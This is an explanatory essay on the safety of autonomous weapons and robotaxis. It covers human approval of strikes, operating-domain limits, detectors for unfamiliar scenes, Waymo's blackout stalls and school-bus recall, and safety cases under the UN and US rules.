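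The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days while some 60 Patriot units were operating, which gave the systems millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in a million, which would be excellent on almost any test, could produce several such mistakes. The Patriots also intercepted the Iraqi ballistic missiles they engaged, so turning the systems off would have led to deaths as well.

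Overload makes approval even less useful. In Bloomberg's 2024 report on Maven, one targeting officer said he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with the system, compared with 30 without it. At 80 an hour, he would have an average of 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

Suppose that one proposed target in ten is wrong, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones when he has two minutes for each target but only 30% when he has 45 seconds. Moving to the faster pace raises the number of wrong targets he lets through from 0.6 to 5.6 an hour, a more than ninefold increase, while the number of correct targets rises less than threefold. Only the pace comes from the report, and the error and catch rates are hypothetical. The real catch rates would be worth measuring because they determine whether the extra speed is justified.

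A human reviewer may also be looking at the same image as the software. A dummy tank that fools the software is then more likely than usual to fool the reviewer too, just as fog can cause a camera and a LiDAR to fail together. Checking another source of information, such as a radio intercept or a view from a different angle, would help more than having someone review the same image.

Human approval also depends on a working link. Once jamming cuts the link, nobody can withdraw approval. If a bus then drives between the drone and its target in the last half minute before the strike, only the software can call off the strike, even if a person chose the target.

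### When a less reliable system may be the better choice

Requiring AI to make no mistakes in war would hold it to a standard that no soldier meets. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Some of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship as if to attack, although the ship's computers correctly recorded it climbing.

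A commander also has to choose among the available options. A drone that sometimes picks the wrong vehicle may be better than a piloted drone that can't reach any vehicle through the jamming, or than sending infantry. To see how far this argument goes, suppose pilots choose a correct target 90% of the time but only 15% of their drones arrive, while autonomous drones choose correctly 80% of the time and 75% of them arrive. The arrival rates are the middle of the ranges CSIS reported, and the identification rates are made up.

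| For every 100 drones | Correct target hit | Wrong target hit | Never arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, under jamming | 13.5 | 1.5 | 85 |
| Autonomous | 60 | 15 | 25 |

The autonomous drones are worse than pilots at identifying targets, but they hit over four times as many correct targets and ten times as many wrong ones. To match the autonomous drones' 60 correct hits, pilots would need about 444 drones and would hit 6.7 wrong targets, fewer than half as many as the autonomous drones hit.

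If the wrong targets are inflatable tanks, the autonomous system is clearly the better choice, because losing 15 drones to them is much cheaper than building another 344. If they are ambulances, the system may be unacceptable however much money it saves. The last column matters too, because a drone that never arrives still comes down somewhere with its explosives. The Zaporizhzhia drone would belong in that column.

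A proper trial could settle much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of these weapons. It would randomly assign the same set of missions to pilots alone, autonomous drones, and pilots with AI guidance, all under the same jamming. A separate team would place the real vehicles, dummies and civilian traffic, so it would know what every object was. The team could also change its disguises between rounds, since a fixed set would favour whichever group had trained on it. The trial would have to record where every drone ended up and how much time people had to intervene, and count wrong strikes on dummies separately from wrong strikes on people.

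An army could compare autonomous drones with piloted ones on a test range, using harmless drones. The test would still be easier than war, because nobody would be frightened or exhausted, and colleagues rather than an enemy would devise the disguises. If the autonomous drones hit more civilian vehicles than the pilots did for the same number of correct hits, anyone claiming they are the better choice would have to base that claim on the lives and drones they save.

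## Operating limits, monitoring and fallback

Unlike an army, which has to fight where the enemy is, a robotaxi company can refuse to drive in snow or on freeways. Such limits make driving more predictable, but they help only if the car can tell when it has crossed one and has a safe fallback.

### Writing an ODD

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts the limits in an operational design domain (ODD) into scenery (such as road types and permanent signs), environmental conditions (such as weather, light and mobile coverage) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle's own speed). An invented ODD for a city robotaxi might begin like this.

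| Heading | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped city streets with speed limits up to 45 mph | Freeways, unpaved roads, active construction zones |
| Environmental conditions | Day or night, rain up to 7 mm an hour, working mobile connection | Snow or ice, standing water, visibility below 100 metres |
| Dynamic elements | Ordinary traffic, cyclists and pedestrians, own speed up to 45 mph | Parades, street festivals, crowds in the road |

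A vaguer entry such as "moderate rain" would give the car no measurable limit. But even precise entries can allow combinations of conditions that their writer may never have considered. This sample allows 45 mph and separately allows fairly heavy rain at night, so it also allows driving at 45 mph in that rain at night.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, separate an ODD's list of parameters and ranges from the relations between them. They argue that experts can often set the ranges but can hardly define all the relations beforehand, especially when weather is involved. Their method builds the ODD from recorded conditions instead. Each record *i* gives any new condition *x* a closeness score *α*ᵢ(*x*), which is near 1 if *x* resembles the record and near 0 if it doesn't. The scores combine as

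*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₃(*x*)) × …

and *x* is inside the ODD if *α*(*x*) reaches a set threshold. If the records include fast driving on dry roads and slow driving in rain, but nothing like fast driving in rain, that combination gets a low score. Somebody still has to decide which records belong in the ODD, since a car may have driven in certain conditions many times without driving well in them.

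Wiesbrock proposes adding how often each condition occurs, so that testers can match their samples to real use. In his example of a driverless train, engineers specify simple frequencies and describe how one condition affects another, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of combinations of conditions.

### Checking the limits on the road

A car can easily check its speed, the time and its position on a map, and a company can check some limits for the whole fleet in advance. Waymo paused all service in San Francisco at 4 am on November 23, 2026, before a series of storms arrived, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). Five days earlier, it had stopped only after flooded streets trapped several of its cars. Pausing before a storm is safer because it doesn't depend on a car judging the depth of a puddle, but it also stops rides on streets that don't flood.

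Other limits, such as worn lane markings, can be seen only on the spot. Training a separate detector for each would take a great deal of work, so Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, 2026) tested whether general vision-language models could detect these conditions without special training. They extended part of the ISO 34503 list to 232 conditions, including 96 kinds of scenery, 55 road markings and 12 kinds of weather, and collected ten photographs of each.

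GPT-4o named the right condition in 40% of the photographs when it was given the whole list at once, and in 73% when the list was divided among five prompts, each written for a specialist in one category and containing step-by-step instructions. When the model was asked to identify the type of road first, the result fell to 22%, because a mistake at that step ruled out correct answers later. With the best prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73%, and Molmo, the weakest of the four models, reached 45%.

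Each photograph had only one label, so this test measured misses but not false alarms. A second test used ordinary street scenes and a smaller set of common objects. GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, and 82% of its reports were correct. Gemini found 98%, but only 71% of its reports were correct. Ünal and colleagues preferred GPT-4o's balance, because a false report can make a car stop needlessly in dense traffic.

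The researchers concluded that a 73% detection rate is too low for a car to rely on the models alone, but that the models could help people audit a route before service starts. All four models are at least a year old, and current ones would probably do better. However, the photographs were mostly taken in daylight and chosen to show each condition clearly, and the conditions would be harder to see through a wet windscreen at night.

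### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A scene can be inside the ODD and still be unfamiliar to the model, like the rare traffic sign mentioned earlier. Hodge and colleagues contrast that sign with a Chinese one, which is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. The model may also fail to learn a sign that its training data covered well. Checking the written ODD can catch only the Chinese sign, so engineers also look for inputs that are unfamiliar to the model, whatever kind of distribution shift produced them.

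A typical detector scores how much each scene differs from the training data, for instance by comparing the model's internal representation of the scene with those of training scenes. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can choose the threshold by running the detector on 1,000 familiar scenes kept out of training and picking a value at which only ten cause an alarm. That gives a false alarm rate of about 1%, as long as future familiar scenes resemble those 1,000. Christensen and colleagues set their ODD threshold in much the same way.

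Lowering a detector's threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but causes more false alarms. The rate of missed scenes is harder to measure than the rate of false alarms, because nobody has a representative sample of unforeseen scenes. If a detector is reported to catch 95% of unfamiliar scenes, that figure covers only the kinds of scenes its testers thought of.

Even if the 95% figure is right, most alarms may be false. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar scenes. In 100,000 scenes, the detector would give these results.

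| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar scenes | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

One remedy is to respond only after two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, the detector would still catch 90% of unfamiliar scenes, and 90% of its double alarms would be correct. But errors in consecutive camera frames tend to occur together, so the real gain would be much smaller.

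An alarm that is right 9% of the time is still useful, because an unfamiliar scene is almost 90 times as likely after the alarm as before it. That is a good reason to slow down and look again, but not to brake hard. A false alarm can cause a crash, as happened to a Pony.ai test vehicle in California in October 2021. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a diagnostic check probably mistook a harmless rounding error for an error in the car's position. The driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

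### Stopping and asking for help

A vehicle that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a safe stop. In SAE's scale of automation, this ability separates level 4 from level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. Stopping in a parking space is safer than stopping at the kerb, which is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he reasons that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a busy lane to wait for advice when a human driver would not pause there. California now requires companies to describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, and how the cars come to a controlled stop if they can't reach one.

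Moving to a better stopping place can also cause harm. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over, when staying stopped in the lane would have been safer.

Remote assistance is meant to make such stops rarer, since a person can often see at once that the way is clear. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Its fleet has more than 2,500 cars, so there is about one assistant for every 36. That ratio is reasonable if cars seldom need help and do not all need it at once.

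### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early on, when it had far fewer cars.

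Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account of the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. It reported that the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, the assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots.

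Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they needed outside help, by the regulator's definition. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so dividing 1,593 by the number of dark signals would not give a failure rate.

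City records show that the stops disrupted emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a street that firefighters needed to reach a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars be removed.

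Two details complicate Waymo's explanation. First, the surge in requests can't account for every obstruction, because firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic at about 2:20 pm, nearly three hours before the surge. Second, most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, because cancelling new rides doesn't move a car that is already stuck.

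Some experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's later account mostly supports him, because it describes a system that worked for each car until too many cars used it.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a company has 800 cars in a city and 20 remote assistants, who each answer one request a minute. On a normal day the cars send ten requests a minute, so help usually comes at once. Then the lights go out and the cars send 30 requests a minute, ten more than the assistants can answer.

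backlog after *t* minutes = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × *t* = (30 − 20) × *t*

If requests kept coming at that rate, 300 cars would be waiting after half an hour, and the next car to ask would wait 15 minutes. In reality, waiting cars send no new requests, so the backlog would grow more slowly and level off at about 267 cars, with a third of the fleet standing still. The assistants could then keep up because the other 533 cars would send only 20 requests a minute.

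Other drivers can go around one car that waits at a junction for 13 minutes, but if 267 cars do this, they fill lanes, delay buses, and block the crews coming to collect them. Smith noticed that some Waymos were stuck behind other Waymos. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may spend a minute on a car that can't move until someone frees the car in front. Stopping can therefore make sense for each car but be dangerous for the city, and safety tests that examine one car at a time will not find the problem.

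### Waymo's changes and the earthquake question

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should let it act before a large backlog builds up. It can also mark a blackout area for the whole fleet. A Waymo director says in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, that cars at dark signals in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the invented queue, halving the requests would bring them to 15 a minute, which 20 assistants could handle.

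This also removes a human check at junctions that are more dangerous than usual. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging but a small sample. Even if none led to a crash, the rule of three would only exclude crash rates above about one in 2,300 crossings, and people had confirmed some of those crossings.

Waymo's cars had a different problem on July 4, 2026, one that better handling of dark signals would not have solved. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymos were again part of the gridlock. Some idled so long that their batteries ran out, and they blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*.

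Critics want companies to prove in advance that their fleets can cope with an earthquake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman says regulators would be "derelict" not to demand such proof after the blackout. Missy Cummings, a former federal road safety adviser, wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both think companies should need further permits as their fleets grow. San Francisco's agencies asked the state to require emergency plans that match fleet size and to have companies test them in joint exercises. They noted that an earthquake can start fires and destroy roads, so robotaxis may have to get off an evacuation route quickly.

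Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address. Waymo is right that its cars handled most dark signals. But an earthquake could also cut mobile coverage, and then extra remote assistants couldn't help because the cars couldn't reach them. A company could test how its cars would respond fairly cheaply by disconnecting a group of them from remote help on a closed course, with the signals off and debris in the road, and recording where they stop.

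California's rules of April 2026 meet some of these demands. Since July, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and they must report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. But in mid-July Mayor Lurie was still asking the state for proof that the systems could handle large incidents, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported. Keeping robotaxis away from big events is simpler, but Smith told the station that it can't be permanent, because people who depend on the cars still have to get to work.

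### Opponents who use the limits

Rain can take a car outside its operating limits by chance, but an opponent who knows those limits can do it deliberately. An opponent can also trigger the car's fallback on purpose, as activists did with traffic cones in 2023.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have a related weakness, because testers choose the scenes used to measure their detection rate but not those used to measure their false alarm rate. An opponent can search for an input that misleads the driving system but that the detector still scores as familiar. Researchers have evaded detectors of altered images in a similar way.

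Remote assistance gives an opponent a third target, because its capacity is limited. In the invented queue, anyone who could cause more than ten extra requests a minute would start a backlog on an ordinary day. A coordinated group might manage that, though one person with a cone couldn't. California's new rules also let local emergency officials send electronic orders that clear robotaxis from an area. This should keep fire scenes open, but companies must be able to recognise forged orders. Otherwise, an opponent could use one to remove robotaxis from a whole district.

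For a robotaxi, stopping is usually still the right response to suspected interference, since a blocked street is better than a collision. A company can reduce what an opponent gains by having cars pull over instead of stopping in the lane, and by sending someone to the car quickly. Military systems can rely less on stopping. If an army's drones could operate only where nobody was jamming, the enemy could ground them by switching on a jammer.

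Some operating limits are harder for an enemy to defeat than others. A drone that must end its attack after 20 minutes can enforce that limit with an onboard clock, whatever the enemy does to its radio link. A limit on where it may attack is weaker, because it depends on the drone's estimate of its position, and false satellite signals can put that estimate inside the permitted area when the drone is outside it.

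## Safety cases and the evidence behind them

A robotaxi company relies on operating limits, monitoring and remote help, and somebody has to argue that the combination is safe enough to carry passengers. Engineers call this written argument a safety case. It starts from a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets", presents evidence from tests, analyses and driving records, and explains why that evidence supports the claim.

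Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. They suit driverless cars too, because nobody can write one fixed test that covers everything a car will meet.

### A small safety case for crossings

The claim "the vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings" is too vague to test, because it doesn't define a crossing or give an acceptable failure rate. A usable version might be that, inside its operational design domain, the vehicle yields to anyone on a crossing or about to step onto one, and fails to do so no more than once in 100,000 encounters. The argument could then divide yielding into four steps.

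| The car has to | Possible evidence | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Know where the crossing is | Map checks, camera tests | A road crew moved the crossing this morning |
| Detect the pedestrian in time | Labelled recordings, track tests with dummies | A parked van hides a child |
| Predict that the person will cross | Comparison with recorded behaviour | Someone looks at a phone, then steps out |
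| Stop, and stay stopped | Simulation, brake tests | Another part of the software decides the car is in the way |

If each of the four steps fails at most once in 400,000 encounters, the car fails at most once in 100,000. Unlike multiplying the miss rates of a camera and a LiDAR, adding the steps' failure rates gives a safe upper limit even when the failures are related, because any overlap only lowers the total. But by the rule of three, showing that one step meets that standard takes 1.2 million encounters without a failure. No closed course could stage that many, which is why developers depend so much on simulation.

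The addition also assumes that the four steps include every way of failing, and they don't. A remote assistant could look at the camera view, miss the pedestrian and tell the car to go. Testing the four steps more would not reveal this failure, because the argument leaves it out.

The parked van shows a different weakness. At 25 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes firmly needs about 16 metres to stop. If the child appears 12 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time even with perfect detection. At 15 mph it needs only about 7 metres, so the claim depends on whether the car slows down near parked vans before it has seen anybody.

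A car could also yield every time and still cause harm by braking so hard that the driver behind hits it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns developers against treating a system as safe because it does what they intended. In one of her examples, the car is meant to get into the right lane for a turn, but a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The crossing case needs a similar second claim about the traffic behind.

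### Known and unknown scenarios

Most older safety standards deal with things that break, such as a worn brake or a dead sensor. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm that occurs when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Khlaaf explains that this needs different methods because software failures are systematic. Engineers can measure how often a hardware part fails at random, but a software failure recurs in the same circumstances until somebody changes the design.

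The standard sorts scenarios into a grid by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. For the crossing, the grid might contain these scenarios.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult on a marked crossing in daylight | A pedestrian against a low sun, which the engineers know can blind the camera |
| **Unknown** | A stilt walker, whom nobody has tested but the car would detect | Two people carrying a mattress, whom nobody has tested and the car would miss |

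The aim is to shrink both unsafe boxes until the remaining risk is acceptable. Finding the mattress problem moves it from the unknown unsafe box to the known unsafe box, but the car is no safer until someone fixes the problem. A company whose list of known hazards is growing may therefore be doing good work.

Each kind of test is useful for a different part of the grid. Scenario tests check known hazards one by one and show whether a repair has worked. Simulation can vary a known scenario thousands of times, changing the pedestrian's speed or the angle of the sun, to find unsafe cases close to those the engineers had already thought of. Track tests are slow and few, but they use real brakes and tyres, so they can reveal that a scenario in the "known safe" box is unsafe. Only driving on public roads exposes the car to situations that nobody imagined, and finding them this way is very slow.

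Developers often report how much of their scenario list they have covered. Suppose a list has ten features, such as weather and the number of pedestrians, with five settings for each. That makes nearly 10 million combinations (5^10). A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings, so a developer could truthfully report 100% coverage of pairs after trying fewer than one in 100,000 combinations.

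Testing all 10 million would still cover only what is on the list. If nobody thought to include "carrying a mattress", the omission doesn't lower the percentage. The tests' pass conditions can also have gaps. A school-bus test that ends when the car stops will pass a car that stops for three seconds and then drives on.

### When to believe a simulator

A simulation is credible evidence only where somebody has compared it with reality. In a simple check, engineers run the same crossing scenario many times on a track and in the simulator, then compare the gaps between the stopped car and the dummy. Suppose the real car stops 0.2 metres closer on average than the simulator predicts, and the difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If the simulator shows the car passing with a gap of half a metre, the real car would have about a 23% chance of touching the dummy,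 assuming the errors follow a normal curve. Bringing that chance below 1% would require a simulated gap of at least 1.13 metres.

The comparison also covers only the conditions of the track tests. If those tests all took place on dry asphalt, the 1.13 metres cannot be assumed to hold on wet leaves. Engineers also need to check the simulated pedestrians' reactions against how people react on real streets. A good safety case would record which version of the software produced the results and state these limits next to them.

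### UL 4600 and Waymo's method

UL 4600 is an American standard from 2020 for evaluating autonomous products, and Koopman led the drafting. It requires the developer to write a safety case, and it provides long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the case must either address or give a reason for leaving out. An independent assessor checks the case. The standard doesn't set stopping distances or a required number of miles, and following it is voluntary.

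Its most useful idea may be the safety performance indicator, which ties a measurement to one claim and sets a threshold that would show the claim to be false. For the crossing, it could be the number of failures to yield per 100,000 encounters over the past three months. If that number exceeds one, the claim is in doubt even if the fleet's overall crash rate is excellent.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Waymo's researchers, describes the company's approach. They aim to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", and divide hazards among the design of the vehicle and its hardware, the way it drives, and the running of the service. They assess both whether the argument is sound and whether each piece of evidence is trustworthy. The paper describes the method but doesn't include the finished case, so an outsider can't use it to check whether the argument for a particular release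 is sound.

As one kind of safety evidence, Waymo compares its software with a model of an ideal human driver, who is never drunk or tired and always watches the road. This is a much higher standard than the average driver. In 2022 Waymo reported that the model would have avoided 62.5% of a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona, and that its software would have avoided 75%. But Waymo built the model and ran the simulations itself, and the two results differ by only a few crashes.

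### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards made the safety case part of international regulation. The forum adopted two versions of the rules because countries differ in how they check cars. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and the Global Technical Regulation also suits countries, such as the United States, that don't require this approval.

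Both versions require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, write a safety case, and test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News reported that auditors check the management system, that virtual tests must meet credibility criteria, and that the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles and reporting on them after launch. Each vehicle also needs a data recorder.

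According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A fixed test is easy to check, but a manufacturer can tune its car to pass it, and the test goes out of date. A safety case can cover a new design or an unusual city, but two competent regulators could disagree about the same case.

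The required standard of driving also leaves room for judgement. The car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, but manufacturers will have to argue for their own way of measuring competence. Waymo's ideal human driver is one candidate.

Much therefore depends on the people who read the safety case. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to countries that receive vehicles approved elsewhere. Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, so a country that accepts foreign approvals is trusting another country's experts. China based its national regulation on the draft and is adding more detailed provisions.

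The rules also contain lists, which have the same problem as any list of scenarios. In May, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the participants put off the question. The draft already described the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

### Self-certification in the United States

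In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, not how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate once the car is on sale and order a recall.

Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, doesn't fit easily into this system. Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and told NHTSA that the cars complied with every applicable standard. The agency opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to such a car.

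That decision may be reasonable for some standards, since a car with no driver has little need for a driver's mirror. But the audit covers equipment, so even if Tesla passes with no faults, the public will still not know whether the Cybercab yields to pedestrians.

The House passed a bill to set national rules, the SELF DRIVE Act, in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. In early 2026, House members drafted a new bill of the same name that would require developers to prepare a safety case. It would also let each company sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year that don't meet every existing standard, instead of the current 2,500. The American delegation backed the UN's Global Technical Regulation and said it would publish the draft regulation for public comment. A country that supports the regulation still has to put it into its own law, and the Cybercab audit is going ahead under the existing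 system.

Self-certification is fast, and Waymo achieved its low crash rates under it. But the government might not examine a driving fault until after it has appeared on the street.

### The school-bus recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and down its other side, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo said that neither the lights nor the stop sign was visible from the car's angle (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October, reasoning that a fleet driving two million miles a week had very likely done this before.

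The Austin school district filmed Waymo vehicles committing 19 school bus violations between August 19 and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one, a car started moving while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo gave its explanation in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August, a software release changed how the cars predicted what others would do. After that, the software in a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. This could happen even if neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was faulty by itself, which illustrates why test results from one release may not apply to the next.

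Waymo's engineers found the cause in October after noticing that such events were becoming more common. The company sent out a fix between November 5 and 17 and recalled 3,067 cars in December, when all of them already had the new software. It reported no collisions. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district disagreed, having counted five more incidents in November after Waymo told it about software updates. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads around schools during pick-up and drop-off, but the company declined.

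Those five incidents may have involved cars still running the old software, since all 19 filmed violations came before the rollout finished on November 17. They therefore don't prove that the fix had failed.

The later violations are harder to explain away. School Transportation News reported that in December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars, and that another two or three violations followed. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's total was 24 by January 20. A school police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

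The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes one case in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did no better that morning. The Waymo's failure was unrelated to the cause the company had fixed in November.

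On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025 (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March" (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

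### Checking a repair to a rare failure

The fix may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the period since the fix has been much longer. Suppose there were 20 violations in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school. Then 60% of the violations came after the fix, but the weekly rate dropped by more than half. If the fleet also grew, the rate per stopped school bus encountered dropped further. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars encountered stopped school buses, and it asked Waymo for that information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

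A small test can't settle the matter either. Suppose the unrepaired software wrongly passed one stopped bus in 1,000. If the December test had included 200 encounters, that software would still have had an 82% chance of no failures. It takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at all, and about 30,000 to show that it has fallen to a tenth of its original level. The test could still have been useful for collecting data on unfamiliar lights and stop arms, which seems to have been its main purpose.

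Waymo's statement about citations is better evidence of improvement than it may seem. Austin counted five violations in the two months after the first 19, a period that included school holidays. If the city's buses had kept recording just one every two weeks, they would have recorded about 12 in the roughly 24 weeks of school since March. The chance of recording none at that rate would be e^(−12), or about one in 160,000. If the cameras and the police are working as before, something has probably improved a great deal.

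That doesn't show the November fix worked, however, because the violations continued through the winter. NHTSA and Waymo could both be right if the fix was inadequate in November but the cars were much better by spring.

It also matters how a company defines the failure it is repairing. Waymo's recall described a cause, the software's mistaken assessment that the car was in the way, and linked 12 citations to it. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven were not among those 12, either because they had other causes or because they had not led to a citation. NHTSA defined the problem by its result and asked about every case in which a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop arm out. If a company counts only failures with the cause it has fixed, its count can fall to zero while its cars still pass stopped school buses.

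### The Nimrod criticism

In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the work as form-filling. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and didn't make this clear to its customer.

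Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She thinks engineers should look for ways in which the system is unsafe. A robotaxi company also has a financial reason to favor supporting evidence, because it earns nothing from a car if its own safety case doesn't justify putting the car on the road.

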